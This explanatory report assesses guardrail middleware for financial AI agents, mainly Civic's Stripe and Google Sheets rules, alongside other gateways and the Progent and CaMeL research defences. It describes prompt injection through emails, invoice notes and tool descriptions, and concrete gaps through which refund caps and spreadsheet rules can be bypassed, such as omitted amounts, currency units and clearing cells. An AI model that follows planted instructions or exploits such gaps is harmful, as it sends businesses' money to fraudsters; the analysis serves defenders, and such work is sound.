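# Can third-party guardrail products be trusted as the safety layer for financial AI agents?

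## What guardrail middleware is and where it sits

Guardrail middleware is third-party software that sits between an AI agent and the services it uses, and blocks, limits or edits what passes between them. A financial AI agent is a language model that can call tools to move money or change financial records. It might issue a refund, raise an invoice, or overwrite a cell in the spreadsheet a finance team uses to pay suppliers. The deployer is the business that buys the middleware and runs the agent, and it wants the agent to do useful work without sending money to the wrong place.

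The main reason to put a check outside the model is prompt injection, in which text in the data an agent reads (an email, a spreadsheet cell, an invoice note) makes it follow someone else's instructions. An outside check is justified if the model sometimes fails and some of those failures cost money. Civic's *Guardrails Overview* makes a stronger claim than this argument needs, that an AI assistant "cannot distinguish between legitimate requests and prompt injection attacks".

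Civic, the vendor of that product, is the main case here because its public documentation lists its rules one by one. It connects agents to more than 95 outside services and calls itself "the security layer for AI agents". The word "the" suggests that an agent needs no other security layer, which is an important claim when the agent handles money.

### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text. Software around the model turns some of that text into tool calls, which are requests to other systems. Each call contains the name of a tool and its parameters, such as `create_refund` with a payment identifier and an amount. Many products send these calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic offered it as a single protocol to replace custom integrations for each data source.

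The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes how a model uses a server's tools through a client, the program that runs the model and sends requests on its behalf. The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected parameters. The model picks a tool, and the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result to the client, which passes it to the model. Because the model doesn't communicate with the server directly, someone can insert a check at several points along the path.

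An agent whose refund is blocked may try again. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can report a failed call as an ordinary result with an error flag, and the specification recommends that clients show such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry with different parameters. MCP also has no protocol-level session, so a server cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next. A gateway that enforces a daily refund limit therefore has to track the total itself.

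The same document says that a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call. In standards, "should" means recommended but not required, so an agent that runs overnight with nobody able to deny its calls can still comply with the protocol.

The middleware routes the agent's tool calls through a server called a gateway. The agent's client connects to the gateway as it would to any other MCP server, and the gateway makes the requests to Stripe, the payments company. A connector is the set of tools that a gateway offers for one service.

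### One refund, from the email to Stripe's reply

*Guardrails for money movement*, on Stripe's developer blog, describes a refund agent built with software from the start-up Portia AI. In the example, a customer emails to ask for his money back on a hoverboard he bought three days earlier, because it did not work when he turned it on. The agent compares the email with a written refund policy, finds the customer and the payment in Stripe, asks a person for approval and creates the refund. It connects to Stripe through Stripe's own MCP server. Suppose a deployer instead sends the same request through Civic's Stripe connector, using the tools and rules listed on Civic's *Stripe* page.

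1. The client connects to Civic's gateway and asks for the list of tools. It has to identify itself to Civic, but it holds no Stripe credential.
2. The agent reads the email and the refund policy. No Stripe rule applies yet, because nobody has called Stripe. If the email contains a hidden instruction to refund ten other orders as well, this is where it enters.
3. The agent calls `list_customers` with the customer's email address. Civic can check the request first, for instance by limiting how many customers a query returns. It then calls Stripe with the credential it has stored, and can redact email addresses from the answer before the agent receives it.
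4. The agent calls `list_payment_intents` (a payment intent is Stripe's record of one payment) to find the hoverboard purchase. A response filter can hide payments whose status the deployer has not approved.
5. A person approves the refund, if the deployer has built that step. In Portia's example a hook in the agent's own software pauses the run before the refund call and waits for someone to type "y". That check runs on the deployer's side, before anything reaches a gateway.
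6. The agent calls `create_refund`. Civic offers two request rules here, one that blocks refunds by non-administrators and one that caps the amount. If either rule fails the call, Stripe never receives it.
7. Civic sends the call to Stripe with the stored credential. Stripe applies whatever limits it enforces itself and creates the refund.
8. Stripe's reply travels back through Civic's response filters to the agent, and Civic logs the tool name, parameters, response, time and agent identity.

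The refund has already been made by step 8, so any check meant to protect the payment has to run at step 7 or earlier. A response filter can keep a card number or an injected instruction from reaching the model, which may prevent the next bad call, but it cannot reverse this refund.

Civic states that it stores the access tokens and API keys, that the agent never sees them, and that only its hub can use them to make tool calls. If that is right, it is the best feature of the design, because an agent that has never held the Stripe key cannot use it to bypass the gateway. The agent could still do so if it obtained another copy of the key from elsewhere in the deployer's systems. Civic's Stripe page does not specify what kind of Stripe credential the connector holds or how broad its permissions are, so a deployer would have to ask.

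The stored credential keeps all the permissions the service gave it. Civic makes this point in its catalogue of example agents, using Google Calendar. A single OAuth scope (the permission a user grants when connecting an app to an account) allows reading and writing on all of the user's calendars, and Civic's rules then narrow what the gateway does with the same token. Civic concludes that its guardrails are "strictly stronger than OAuth scopes". The rules are more precise, but they limit only the calls that go through the gateway, whereas a scope limits anyone who holds the token, however they use it. A deployer would therefore want both.

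### Civic's rules and the levels they apply at

Civic's guardrails began as a Civic labs project and still work as a proxy between AI assistants and MCP tools. Request rules run before the tool and can block a call, validate its parameters or restrict which operations are available. Response filters run after it and can redact, transform, shorten or remove parts of the tool's reply.

According to Civic's overview, fourteen ready-made guardrails are available for every connector. Four block material in requests (personal data in general, credit card numbers, US Social Security numbers, and prompt injection), seven redact the same sorts of material from responses, and three reshape data so the model has less to process. None concerns amounts or payees. Any check specific to money has to come from the rules for a particular connector or from values the deployer fills in.

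A deployer can attach a rule to one tool, to a whole connector, or to every tool in a toolkit, which is the bundle of tools assembled for a particular use. Policies also sit at three levels:

- An account policy applies to all users and all toolkits, e.g. a company-wide rule on redacting personal data.
- A toolkit policy applies to one toolkit, e.g. a block on write operations in production.
- A user policy applies to one person, e.g. that person's own list of forbidden terms.

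A lower level cannot override a higher one. If the finance department caps refunds at $500 for the account, a user-level rule should not be able to raise the cap to $5,000. The overview has no example of two different caps on the same tool. Presumably the stricter one applies, but a deployer should check, since this is easy to test.

Administrators manage all this through a web interface or by asking an assistant in plain English, and Civic's sample requests include one for removing a guardrail. Civic requires account-management permission for such changes. It says that production agents cannot call the endpoint of its configuration chat, and that a feature called toolkit locking prevents a compromised agent from switching toolkits or removing its own guardrails. These separations are sensible, but whether they hold in a given installation depends on which assistant a member of staff has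 connected, and with whose permissions.

All of this is evidence of what Civic claims to offer, not that it works. The guardrail counts are also inconsistent. On the Stripe page, Civic announces 24 connector-specific guardrails across 10 operations, but the table beneath lists 23 across 14. On the Google Sheets page, it announces 42 across 7 but lists 33 across 10. Somebody probably updated one part of the page and not the other, and the mismatch has no bearing on whether the refund cap works. Still, because of these discrepancies, a deployer should check each rule it relies on in the live product.

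### The same pattern in other products

Other vendors put the check in much the same place. LiteLLM is a gateway through which applications reach language models and tools. LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* describes checks that run before, during or after a tool call and either block the call or mask part of the text. LiteLLM mostly provides the points where checks run, and the deployer plugs in other products to do the detection, such as Amazon's Bedrock guardrails or Presidio, which detects personal data. LiteLLM also runs a check earlier than any in the refund trace, when the gateway fetches the list of tools. The model reads each tool's description to choose a tool, so an outside server can hide an instruction there. LiteLLM scans the descriptions, leaves any tool that fails off the list, and refuses calls to it even from a client that already knows its name.

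In MintMCP's *Gateway middleware*, the deployer does more of the work, writing a short JavaScript function that the gateway runs on every matching tool call. A function that runs before the call can allow it, block it with a reason the agent sees, or rewrite its arguments before they reach the service. One that runs afterwards can allow, block or rewrite the result. Because the function can look things up in outside systems, it could in principle check a refund against the order database, which a fixed cap on the amount cannot do. The deployer is responsible for the code and its bugs, and must choose whether calls go through or stop when the function crashes.

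The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare built a coarser guardrail, first for its own staff. In *WriteGuard*, Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe a layer that gives each tool a risk tier, from reading data up to "critical" actions such as triggering a production deployment. Cloudflare placed the tool that merges code in the critical tier and disabled it, so WriteGuard stops any call to it before the tool's own code runs. WriteGuard labels permitted writes to show that an agent acted for a named person. They describe mostly per-tool policy, with no limits on amounts and no editing of replies. WriteGuard is in private beta for customers.

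Roe-Meschke and Johnson also give the clearest argument for putting the check in the middle. They write that Cloudflare could not rely on controls in the agent's own software because such controls vary from one program to the next and users can switch them off. Portia's approval hook is a control of that kind. It may work well for the agent it was written for, but it does not let a company control agents that other departments set up later.

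The architecture is common enough to discuss in general terms. These vendors' pages offer little evidence of how well it stops attacks, since none of them includes a measured rate of blocked attacks or the result of an outside test.

### Civic's Stripe rules are not Stripe's controls

The guardrails for Stripe in Civic's documentation are rules that Civic runs on its own gateway, for calls that pass through its connector. Stripe did not write them and does not enforce them. The same is true of Google and the controls listed on Civic's *Google Sheets* page. One of them, "Block Protected Range Modification", prevents edits to specified cells through the connector. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the protected ranges that users set in Google Sheets itself, which Google enforces.

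Stripe has its own MCP server. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, when an agent connects to that server with a user's credentials, a person may have to approve a refund in Stripe's Dashboard before it goes through. This is a service-side control, meaning a limit that the payment service, bank or spreadsheet host itself enforces.

Civic's Stripe page does not establish that an agent using Civic's connector gets Stripe's approval step. The connector has a tool called `create_refund`, whereas Stripe's server now handles refunds through a general tool called `stripe_api_write`, which suggests that the connector does not simply mirror the server. Portia's hook has a related problem because it looks for a tool named `create_refund` on Stripe's server, where, according to Stripe's current documentation, the same refund would go through `stripe_api_write`. Checks that rely on a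 tool's name have to be updated when the name changes.

### What "the safety layer" demands

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of claim since the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that a user with a legitimate account might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user or program may do. The list can be drawn as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. For a refund agent, the rows would be agents and the people they act for, the columns would be payments, customers and spreadsheets, and one of the permissions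 would be "refund up to $500".

The analogy still fits. Anderson's hostile user was already inside the system with a valid login, as is an agent that has just read a malicious email. Anderson was also sceptical of adding security to a finished system, which is what guardrail middleware does. However, he was writing about operating systems, where the attacker's program ran on the same machine as the guard. A gateway on a separate server is better isolated from the attacker.

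Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. An agent that handles money needs a fourth.

1. Every relevant action passes through the check. Security engineers call this complete mediation. For a financial agent it means that no refund, transfer or change to a financial record can take effect by a route that avoids the guardrail.
2. Nobody whom the check is meant to restrain can tamper with it. That covers the agent, anyone who can plant text for the agent to read, and any staff member whose own limits the rules set.
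3. The check is small enough to verify. Someone must be able to analyse and test all of it, because otherwise there is no ground for believing that it works in every case. Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. The operating system suspended that confinement while it did work on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Counting the operating system as part of the check did not help, since it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.
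4. The rule expresses the right policy. Anderson could take the policy as given: an outside authority decided who might see what, and the monitor's job was to enforce that decision. Refunds have no such ready-made list. Suppose the cap is $500 and a fraudster persuades the agent to refund $300 for a hoverboard that works perfectly. The check ran, nobody tampered with it, its code is short and correct, and the money is gone all the same. The right rule would have turned on whether the business owed the refund, which is a fact about the customer and the product and does not appear anywhere in the tool call.

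## Checks that run before a payment or a spreadsheet edit

Civic lists 23 rules for Stripe, and 21 are request rules, which can still stop a payment. They check the tool's name, the parameters the agent has filled in and, in some cases, the user's role. Three restrict searches and listings, and the other 18 apply to operations that change something in Stripe.

### Roles, ceilings and names on the Stripe connector

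Ten of those 18 rules block non-administrators from creating refunds, coupons, invoices, invoice items, payment links, prices and products, from finalising invoices, and from changing or cancelling subscriptions. Two tools that write to Stripe, one for creating customers and one for submitting dispute evidence, have no such block.

Civic's Stripe page does not specify whose role the rule checks. A refund agent may involve a customer who writes the email, a support worker who runs the agent, and an administrator who connected the Stripe account. If the rule checks the administrator's role, a stranger's email can influence a call that carries the administrator's authority. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its broad authority on behalf of someone who has none.

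These blocks also do little for an agent whose job is the blocked operation. Civic's catalogue of example agents includes one that creates Stripe invoices from sales data. Every write it makes requires the admin role, so it has to run as an administrator, and the block never stops it. The non-admin rules are a good way to keep refunds away from agents that shouldn't issue them, but the deployer has to rely on something else for an agent that does issue refunds.

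Six rules set numeric limits: a maximum refund, a minimum and maximum unit price, a maximum coupon amount and percentage, and a maximum quantity on a payment link. Civic's *What are guardrails?* describes the template behind such rules. An administrator picks a parameter, by its path if the data is nested, and sets a minimum or maximum, such as a budget of at most $10,000. The rule then compares the parameter's value with that limit.

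Comparing an amount with a limit doesn't show whether the business owes the money. Under a 20% cap on coupons, an agent can still create one for a customer who was promised nothing, and because Civic's tool can make recurring coupons, the discount may repeat every month. None of the listed limits covers the total of an invoice or the effect of changing a subscription.

The remaining two rules check text. One requires product names to fit a pattern. The other lets an agent create customer records only with email addresses from approved domains, which suits a business that sells to a known set of companies. A shop whose customers use Gmail would have to approve gmail.com, and the rule would then accept any Gmail address. The rule applies only when the agent creates a customer record, so it doesn't affect refunds to existing customers.

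### What a $200 refund cap allows

Civic's catalogue describes the refund cap as a ceiling "per transaction". Suppose a deployer sets it at $200, and something else holds the agent to 10 refund calls an hour. The most the agent can refund in a day is then

$200 × 10 × 24 = $48,000.

A manager who approved a $200 limit may not have had in mind the total the agent could pay out, which depends on how long it runs before somebody notices. At $2,000 an hour, the same limits allow $120,000 over the 60 hours from six on Friday evening to six on Monday morning.

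The calculation also assumes a rate limit, but neither Civic's Stripe rules nor its ready-made guardrails include one. *What are guardrails?* lists rate limiting as a general type of guardrail, so Civic may be able to supply one, but a deployer should not assume that it comes with the refund cap. Without a rate limit, the number of refunds depends on how fast the agent works. PolicyLayer's *Secure Your Stripe MCP Server*, a post by a competing gateway vendor, opens with a support agent that issues 200 refunds in three minutes. PolicyLayer says this is "not hypothetical" but cites no incident. The speed is plausible for an agent working through a batch of complaints, and at $200 each the refunds would total $40,000, probably before anyone could respond to an alert.

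Without a limit on the rate or running total of refunds, only Stripe's own rules restrict the loss. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, a business can refund a charge in parts until the full amount has been returned. An agent could refund a $1,000 payment in five calls of $200, each within the cap. Stripe would reject a sixth call, so the total loss can't exceed the value of all payments not yet refunded, but that could be very large for a business with a few months of sales.

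The account balance limits refunds only loosely. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, refunds come out of the available balance. If the balance is too small, Stripe holds card refunds as pending until enough money arrives, while refunds to most other payment methods fail. If a business has $30,000 available and $400,000 in refundable card payments, the first 150 refunds of $200 use up the balance, and the rest wait for the next day's sales. Staff have some time to cancel the pending refunds if they notice them.

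Stripe also sends refunds only to the original payment method, which helps the deployer more because an attacker can't simply direct other customers' refunds to his own card. Unless he has bought something himself, he can only cause damage. Payment methods without native refund support, such as Konbini or PromptPay, may be an exception. For these, Stripe emails the customer to ask for bank details, and its API accepts an address for that email as part of the refund request. If a connector exposes that parameter, an attacker who can influence it might receive the email himself, and a limit on the refund amount would not catch this.

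### Missing amounts and other currencies

Stripe takes amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so a $200 limit is 20,000 cents. The simplest version of the rule would block any call with an amount greater than 20,000.

The amount in a Stripe refund request is optional, and if it is left out, Stripe refunds whatever remains of the payment. An agent could therefore request a refund of a $5,000 payment without stating an amount. A simple rule that blocks refunds above 20,000 cents ($200) would have no number to compare and would let the request through. This can happen without an attack, since leaving out the amount is the normal way to request a full refund.

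Civic's documentation does not make clear how its refund cap handles a call without an amount. Its troubleshooting advice for a guardrail that isn't triggering is to check that the data matches the expected schema path, the place in the request where the rule looks for a value. That suggests that at least some rules do nothing when the value is missing. Civic also has a general template for required fields. If an administrator can apply it to `create_refund`, requiring an amount would prevent calls from avoiding the cap this way, but it would also block the shorthand for a full refund. Rejecting calls without an amount would be a sensible default for any refund cap, and a deployer should ask whether Civic's already does so.

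Currencies cause a less obvious failure. Stripe's *Supported currencies* explains that an amount of 1000 means 10 US dollars, while an amount of 10 means 10 yen, because the yen has no smaller unit. A rule that compares only the number with 20,000 would allow refunds of up to £200 or ¥20,000. Neither limit is what the deployer meant, although the errors are modest.

A rule that converts each refund into dollars before applying the cap can do worse if it assumes that every currency has two decimal places. The yen has none, so the rule would allow yen refunds of up to 100 times the cap. For example, suppose the agent requests a refund of ¥3,000,000, which is $20,000 at an illustrative rate of 150 yen to the dollar. The rule divides by 100, converts the resulting ¥30,000 to $200, and allows the refund.

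A standard list of currencies without decimals doesn't fully solve this, because Stripe makes exceptions. The Icelandic króna has no decimals, but for backwards compatibility Stripe still requires 5 krónur to be entered as 500. A rule that ignored this exception would overestimate refunds a hundredfold and block legitimate ones, though that is a much less serious mistake than the one with the yen.

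A refund request also needn't contain a currency, since the original payment already has one. If a rule uses only the request, an amount of 20,000 could mean $200 or ¥20,000. A reliable gateway looks up the payment's currency and remaining balance and calculates the refund before deciding. A deployer that takes payments in a single currency can ignore this problem, but still has to deal with missing amounts.

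### Counting refunds and checking the order

PolicyLayer's example policy for Stripe allows an agent 10 refunds an hour, with the same limit for creating invoices, finalising invoices, creating payment links and cancelling subscriptions. Tools that create customers and products are limited to 30 calls an hour, and all Stripe tools together to 60 a minute. The gateway keeps a counter and resets it at the start of each period, so an agent could issue 10 refunds at 10:59 and 10 more at 11:00 without exceeding the limit for either hour.

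PolicyLayer's policy limits the number of refunds but not their size. Ten refunds of $5,000 pass within an hour, which makes the company's assurance that "your Stripe balance stays intact" hard to accept. Civic's listed rules limit only the size of each refund. The $48,000 calculation depends on both limits. A deployer who wants a firm daily maximum would do better to cap the total amount refunded each day, because that controls the loss directly.

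PolicyLayer's example also allows any tool that its rules don't name, subject only to the overall limit of 60 calls a minute, or 86,400 a day. Stripe's own server now sends refunds through its general `stripe_api_write` tool, so a policy written for `create_refund` would not count them. PolicyLayer offers a stricter setting that denies every tool the deployer hasn't listed, which is clearly the right default for money. PolicyLayer's registry entry for the refund tool, *create_refund*, rates it a critical financial risk and recommends human approval, which is more cautious than the rate limit in the blog post.

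*refund-guard*, an open-source package by Matt Messinger, limits each refund tool to a single order. The deployer's server loads the order from its own database and creates the tool, and the agent can supply only an amount and a reason. Before calling Stripe or another provider, the package checks whether the order is still within its refund window, whether the item was a final sale, whether the reason is on an approved list, and how much money can still be refunded. It rejects a second $60 refund on a $100 order, for example. If the agent gives no amount, the package assumes a refund of the full remaining balance and checks that figure.

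| | Civic's Stripe rules | PolicyLayer's example policy | *refund-guard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on one refund | Yes | No | Yes, if configured |
| Limit on the number of refunds | None listed | 10 an hour | None listed |
| Refund window and final sales | None listed | No | Yes |
| Earlier refunds on the same order | None listed | No | Yes, from the deployer's records |
| Missing amount | Not documented | No amount check | Checked as a full refund |

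Unusually, *refund-guard* comes with a list of what it does not determine, including who the user is, whether the order belongs to that user, whether the stated reason is true, whether a retried call could pay twice, whether the database is up to date, and whether the refund is fraudulent. Its documentation assigns three of eleven areas of responsibility to the package and the other eight to the deployer and the payment provider. This is the most useful vendor document on refunds considered here, because a deployer can turn it into a list of jobs and assign each one to someone.

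The package sits in the deployer's code and protects only the agents that call it. It also depends on the deployer to forward the approved amount, and the check achieves nothing if the function that calls Stripe ignores that amount. The customer with the working hoverboard can still say it is broken, and the claim could pass if "defective" is an approved reason, the order is three days old, and the refund is well under the cap.

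### Google Sheets: formulas, blanks and clearing

A spreadsheet edit can affect payments indirectly, because staff or another program may later pay whatever the sheet contains. In Civic's Google Sheets connector, the `modify_sheet_values` tool writes, updates and clears cells. Civic lists seven request rules for it.

Two of the rules guard against malicious formulas, which could alter a payment total or send data from the sheet to an outside web address. One blocks formulas and scripts "that could be malicious", but it is unclear whether this covers all formulas or only suspicious ones. The other forces the tool to write values with `RAW`, which keeps a formula such as `=SUM(A1:A10)` as text. With the default, `USER_ENTERED`, Google Sheets treats the value as though a person had typed it, so the same characters become a working formula.

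Forcing `RAW` looks like the stronger of the two, because nobody has to recognise a bad formula. It also preserves account numbers that begin with a zero, which Sheets may shorten if it parses them as numbers. But the agent can't write useful formulas, and an amount it sends as the text "$4,800" stays text, so a sum may leave it out. If someone exports the sheet as a CSV file, another spreadsheet program might also turn the text back into a formula. Because `USER_ENTERED` is the default, the rule has to cover calls that omit the option as well as calls that set it to `USER_ENTERED`.

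A third rule lets the agent write only to empty cells. In a payment sheet, this prevents the agent from replacing an existing supplier's account number. The request doesn't contain the sheet's current contents, so Civic has to look them up.

An agent might get around Civic's empty-cell rule by clearing a cell before writing to it. The same tool can erase a cell if the agent sets `clear_values` to true. Civic warns that this permanently removes the data and suggests that automated agents have a guardrail to block it or require confirmation. However, the rule it lists for this blocks only ranges above a maximum number of cells. An agent could clear the single cell that holds a supplier's account number, which is well below any likely maximum, and then enter a new number. Both calls might pass, depending on whether the empty-cell rule also treats clearing as a change to existing data, which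 Civic's documentation doesn't make clear. A deployer that relies on the empty-cell rule should find a way to block clearing altogether.

The remaining rules protect named spreadsheets, protect named ranges within a sheet, and limit how much data the agent can write at once. The range rule is precise, but it can fail when the sheet's layout changes. Suppose it protects account numbers by the address of their column, D. If someone inserts a column to the left, the account numbers move to column E. Unless Civic follows the move, the rule still protects column D and the agent can edit the account numbers.

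### A wrong account number in a supplier sheet

Suppose a company keeps a spreadsheet of supplier invoices, with columns for the supplier, invoice number, amount, bank account and status. An agent reads emailed invoices and adds a row for each. On Friday, a finance clerk exports the approved rows to the bank.

A fraudster emails an invoice that appears to come from Harlow Packaging, a real supplier. The amount, $4,800, is in line with earlier invoices, but the account number belongs to the fraudster. The email contains no hidden instruction to the agent, which copies the invoice into the spreadsheet as the company asked.

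| Rule | Result for the new row |
|---|---|
| Block formulas | Passes, because the account number is only digits |
| Force `RAW` input | Passes, and Sheets stores the digits exactly |
| Write only to empty cells | Passes, because the row is new |
| Block changes to protected ranges | Passes, because the agent needs access to new rows |
| Limit the size of a write | Passes, because the row has five cells |
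| Limit clearing | Passes, because the agent clears nothing |

On Friday the company pays $4,800 to the wrong account, even though every rule worked as designed. The fraud is in the spreadsheet's data, and the formula rules only protect how the spreadsheet works.

Civic's catalogue contains a similar agent, which processes bills from Bill.com, matches them to purchase orders in Sheets and sends them for approval. Its rules make important spreadsheets read-only, let the agent write only to empty cells, block formulas, force `RAW` input and cap how many cells the agent can read. Matching bills to purchase orders may catch a bill for goods that nobody ordered, but it wouldn't catch a false account number on a bill for a genuine order unless the company also compares the bank details with its own records.

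One general filter, the personal data filter in Civic's *Request Guardrails*, comes closer because it covers bank account numbers in IBAN format. But it would block Harlow's real IBAN as well as the fraudster's, so an agent that records bank details couldn't work with it switched on.

A better solution is to keep the agent from supplying bank details. The company could hold suppliers' account numbers in a separate spreadsheet that the agent can't edit, and have the agent write only a supplier ID, an invoice number and an amount. An existing formula in the payment sheet would then look up the account, so the agent could no longer pass a false account number from an email to the bank. The protected-spreadsheet rule is useful here because the table of account numbers is small and seldom changes. Somebody would still have to verify any change to the table, and the agent could still enter the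 wrong supplier or record an invoice twice.

### Other payment connectors have fewer rules

Civic's connector for CardPointe, a card payment platform, has six tools, including ones that authorise card payments and manage stored payment profiles. Civic states that no guardrails specific to this connector are available. That leaves the fourteen general guardrails, none of which limits payment amounts as the Stripe cap does. CardPointe refunds go through a tool called `manage_transaction`, which also captures and voids payments. Blocking that tool to prevent refunds would also block captures and voids, so a narrower rule would have to examine the tool's parameters.

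Civic lists 28 tools for PayPal. With them, an agent can create a refund, capture the payment for an order, or accept liability for a dispute and close it in the customer's favour. The PayPal page lists no payment cap. The reconciliation agent in Civic's catalogue uses both Stripe and PayPal, but it has specific search and redaction rules for Stripe and only the general guardrails for PayPal. The catalogue's CardPointe agent also relies on the general guardrails, which Civic presents as protection for "all payment operations".

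That description seems too generous. A $50,000 refund would pass all four general request rules if it contained no personal data, card number or sign of prompt injection. The rules can also block ordinary work. The personal-data filter covers email addresses, so turning it on for Stripe would presumably stop the refund agent from looking up a customer by email. To cap amounts in CardPointe or PayPal, a deployer would need to use Civic's general templates, if the product allows that for those tools, or set the limit elsewhere.

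### Why fixed rules are still the most predictable part

Despite these gaps, fixed rules are the most reliable part of the product. A $200 ceiling produces the same result for the same request every time, and an attacker can't change that result with persuasive wording. A tester can learn a great deal about how the rule behaves by trying $199.99, $200.00 and $200.01. A deployer can also calculate the worst case in advance, as with the $48,000. Filters that try to recognise a prompt injection from its wording have none of these advantages.

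These checks are weak because someone has to write the right rule beforehand, and the right rule depends on the task. A cap high enough to allow every legitimate refund would let the agent overpay a smaller one. Researchers have recently tried to make policies specific to the task while keeping the final check mechanical.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) places a separate module between the agent and its tools, in about the same position as Civic's gateway. The module enforces a policy, which is a list of rules on tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) then checks whether each change would allow any new calls. The module applies changes that only tighten the policy,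 but changes that loosen it need approval, either from a person or under a setting that the deployer chooses.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes allowing three more tools, which someone has to approve. Once the agent knows Alice's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to her, which needs no approval. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, but the module blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. Even if the planted text misleads the model that writes the policy, the solver detects the attempt to add a permission.

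Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated tasks while reading planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained useful on both, and that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo required approval. These are large improvements, and much better evidence than any of the vendors offer. But results on benchmark attacks don't show how often a determined fraudster would succeed against a live refund agent.

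A policy of this kind could permit one refund, on the hoverboard payment, up to the price of the hoverboard. A hidden instruction to refund ten other orders would need ten new permissions, which is a real advance on a fixed cap. However, Progent's first policy comes from a trusted user's task, and a support agent's tasks arrive in emails from strangers. Each genuine refund might need a new permission, so the share of updates that require approval could be far higher than 6%. Approving all of them automatically would remove most of the protection.

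*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people write by hand and often get wrong. It also warns that planted text in a tool's reply could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver in Progent's current version seems to answer the second objection, provided someone reviews the requests for new permissions. The first objection still stands, because a solver can prove that a policy hasn't become looser but not that its original limit was right. That objection applies equally to Civic's rules.

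CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, records where each value came from, which a refund cap and Progent's rules on arguments don't do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works. One language model writes a plan from the user's request and never handles untrusted data. A second model reads the untrusted data but has no access to tools. A custom interpreter runs the plan, tracks the origin of each piece of data, and checks the policy before every tool call.

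In the supplier example, a policy might require that any bank account in the payment sheet come from the company's supplier records. The fraudster's number looks valid, but it came from an email, so the interpreter would block the write. This works only if the company has a trusted source to name. If new suppliers also send their bank details by email, genuine and false numbers have the same origin. The hoverboard case is harder still, because the customer is the only source for the claim that it doesn't work.

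*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as far more secure than several simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. One gives the agent only the tools it needs, another marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and a third repeats the user's instructions after that text.

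CaMeL is hard to adopt in practice because it changes how the agent itself works. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that its restricted version of Python is still difficult to analyse, and recommends replacing it with a small language designed for security. A gateway vendor would face a further problem, because it receives a finished tool call with an account number in it and has no record of where that number came from unless the invoice also passed through the gateway.

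## Filters on what the service sends back

Response filters run too late to stop a refund, as the hoverboard example showed. They can still hide a customer's phone number from the agent, or remove an instruction that a stranger planted in an invoice note.

### A blocked reply can hide a completed refund

According to API7's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, the agent receives a failed tool result whether the gateway blocked the call or let it run and withheld the reply.

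Blocking a service's reply could lead an agent to issue the same refund twice. Suppose an agent requests a $40 refund on a $100 order through Stripe. The refund succeeds, but an output filter blocks the reply because something in it looks like personal data. The agent receives an error and may retry. Stripe would probably allow a second $40 refund, since $60 of the payment remains. API7's error message specifies whether the gateway blocked the arguments or the result, but the model has to infer from it that the refund may already have gone through. LiteLLM also returns a blocked result as a tool error.

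Masking the sensitive text lets the rest of the reply through, but neither gateway can mask a number, so both withhold the whole reply if a masking rule matches one. Stripe records the time of each refund as a ten-digit number, the same length as a US phone number, so a loose phone-number pattern could make a completed refund look like a failed one. A deployer can check for this with one small refund, and should have the agent look up the payment before it repeats any refund that returned an error.

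### How redaction works

Redaction has three steps, which Civic illustrates with a customer record:

1. The filter looks for a pattern, such as the form of an email address, or for a field with a particular name, such as `date_of_birth`.
2. It replaces each matching value with `[REDACTED]`, or removes the field.
3. It passes the rest of the reply to the agent.

Sensitive data has to be replaced carefully, because a mistake could leave part of an account number visible. Poehnelt's *Protect Gmail AI Agents with Model Armor* gives sample code that uses Model Armor, a Google service that checks text for attacks and sensitive data. Model Armor returns the position of each match. The code merges overlapping matches, then replaces them from the end of the text backwards, because replacing an early match first would shift the positions of the later ones.

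Civic detects personal data by default on every account, but an administrator has to enable redaction separately. Until then, Civic may recognise an email address in a reply and still send it to the agent. Deployers should check this setting first because it is easy to miss.

Civic's built-in detection covers nine types of data, including email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and dates of birth, but not names or postal addresses. It detects bank account numbers only in the international IBAN format, which US banks don't use, so an American company's supplier list could reach the agent with every account number visible. An administrator can add a custom pattern, but a US account number is just a string of digits, so a pattern broad enough to match all of them would also match many invoice numbers. Removing the field by name is more reliable if the service labels it consistently.

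The filter also has to examine the right part of the reply. AISIX checks ordinary text and structured values but doesn't decode files that a tool returns in base64, a way of writing a file as text. An invoice sent as a base64 PDF would pass through unchecked. The built-in rules for keywords and personal data also check each value separately. If a British supplier's sort code is in one field and its account number in another, a pattern that needs both won't match.

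### What Civic's Stripe filters leave visible

Only two of the rules that Civic lists for Stripe are response filters. Each covers one tool, although several others return similar data.

| Tools | What they return | Specific response filter |
|---|---|---|
| `list_customers` | Customer records | Redacts email addresses |
| `list_payment_intents` | Payments | Shows only payments with an approved status |
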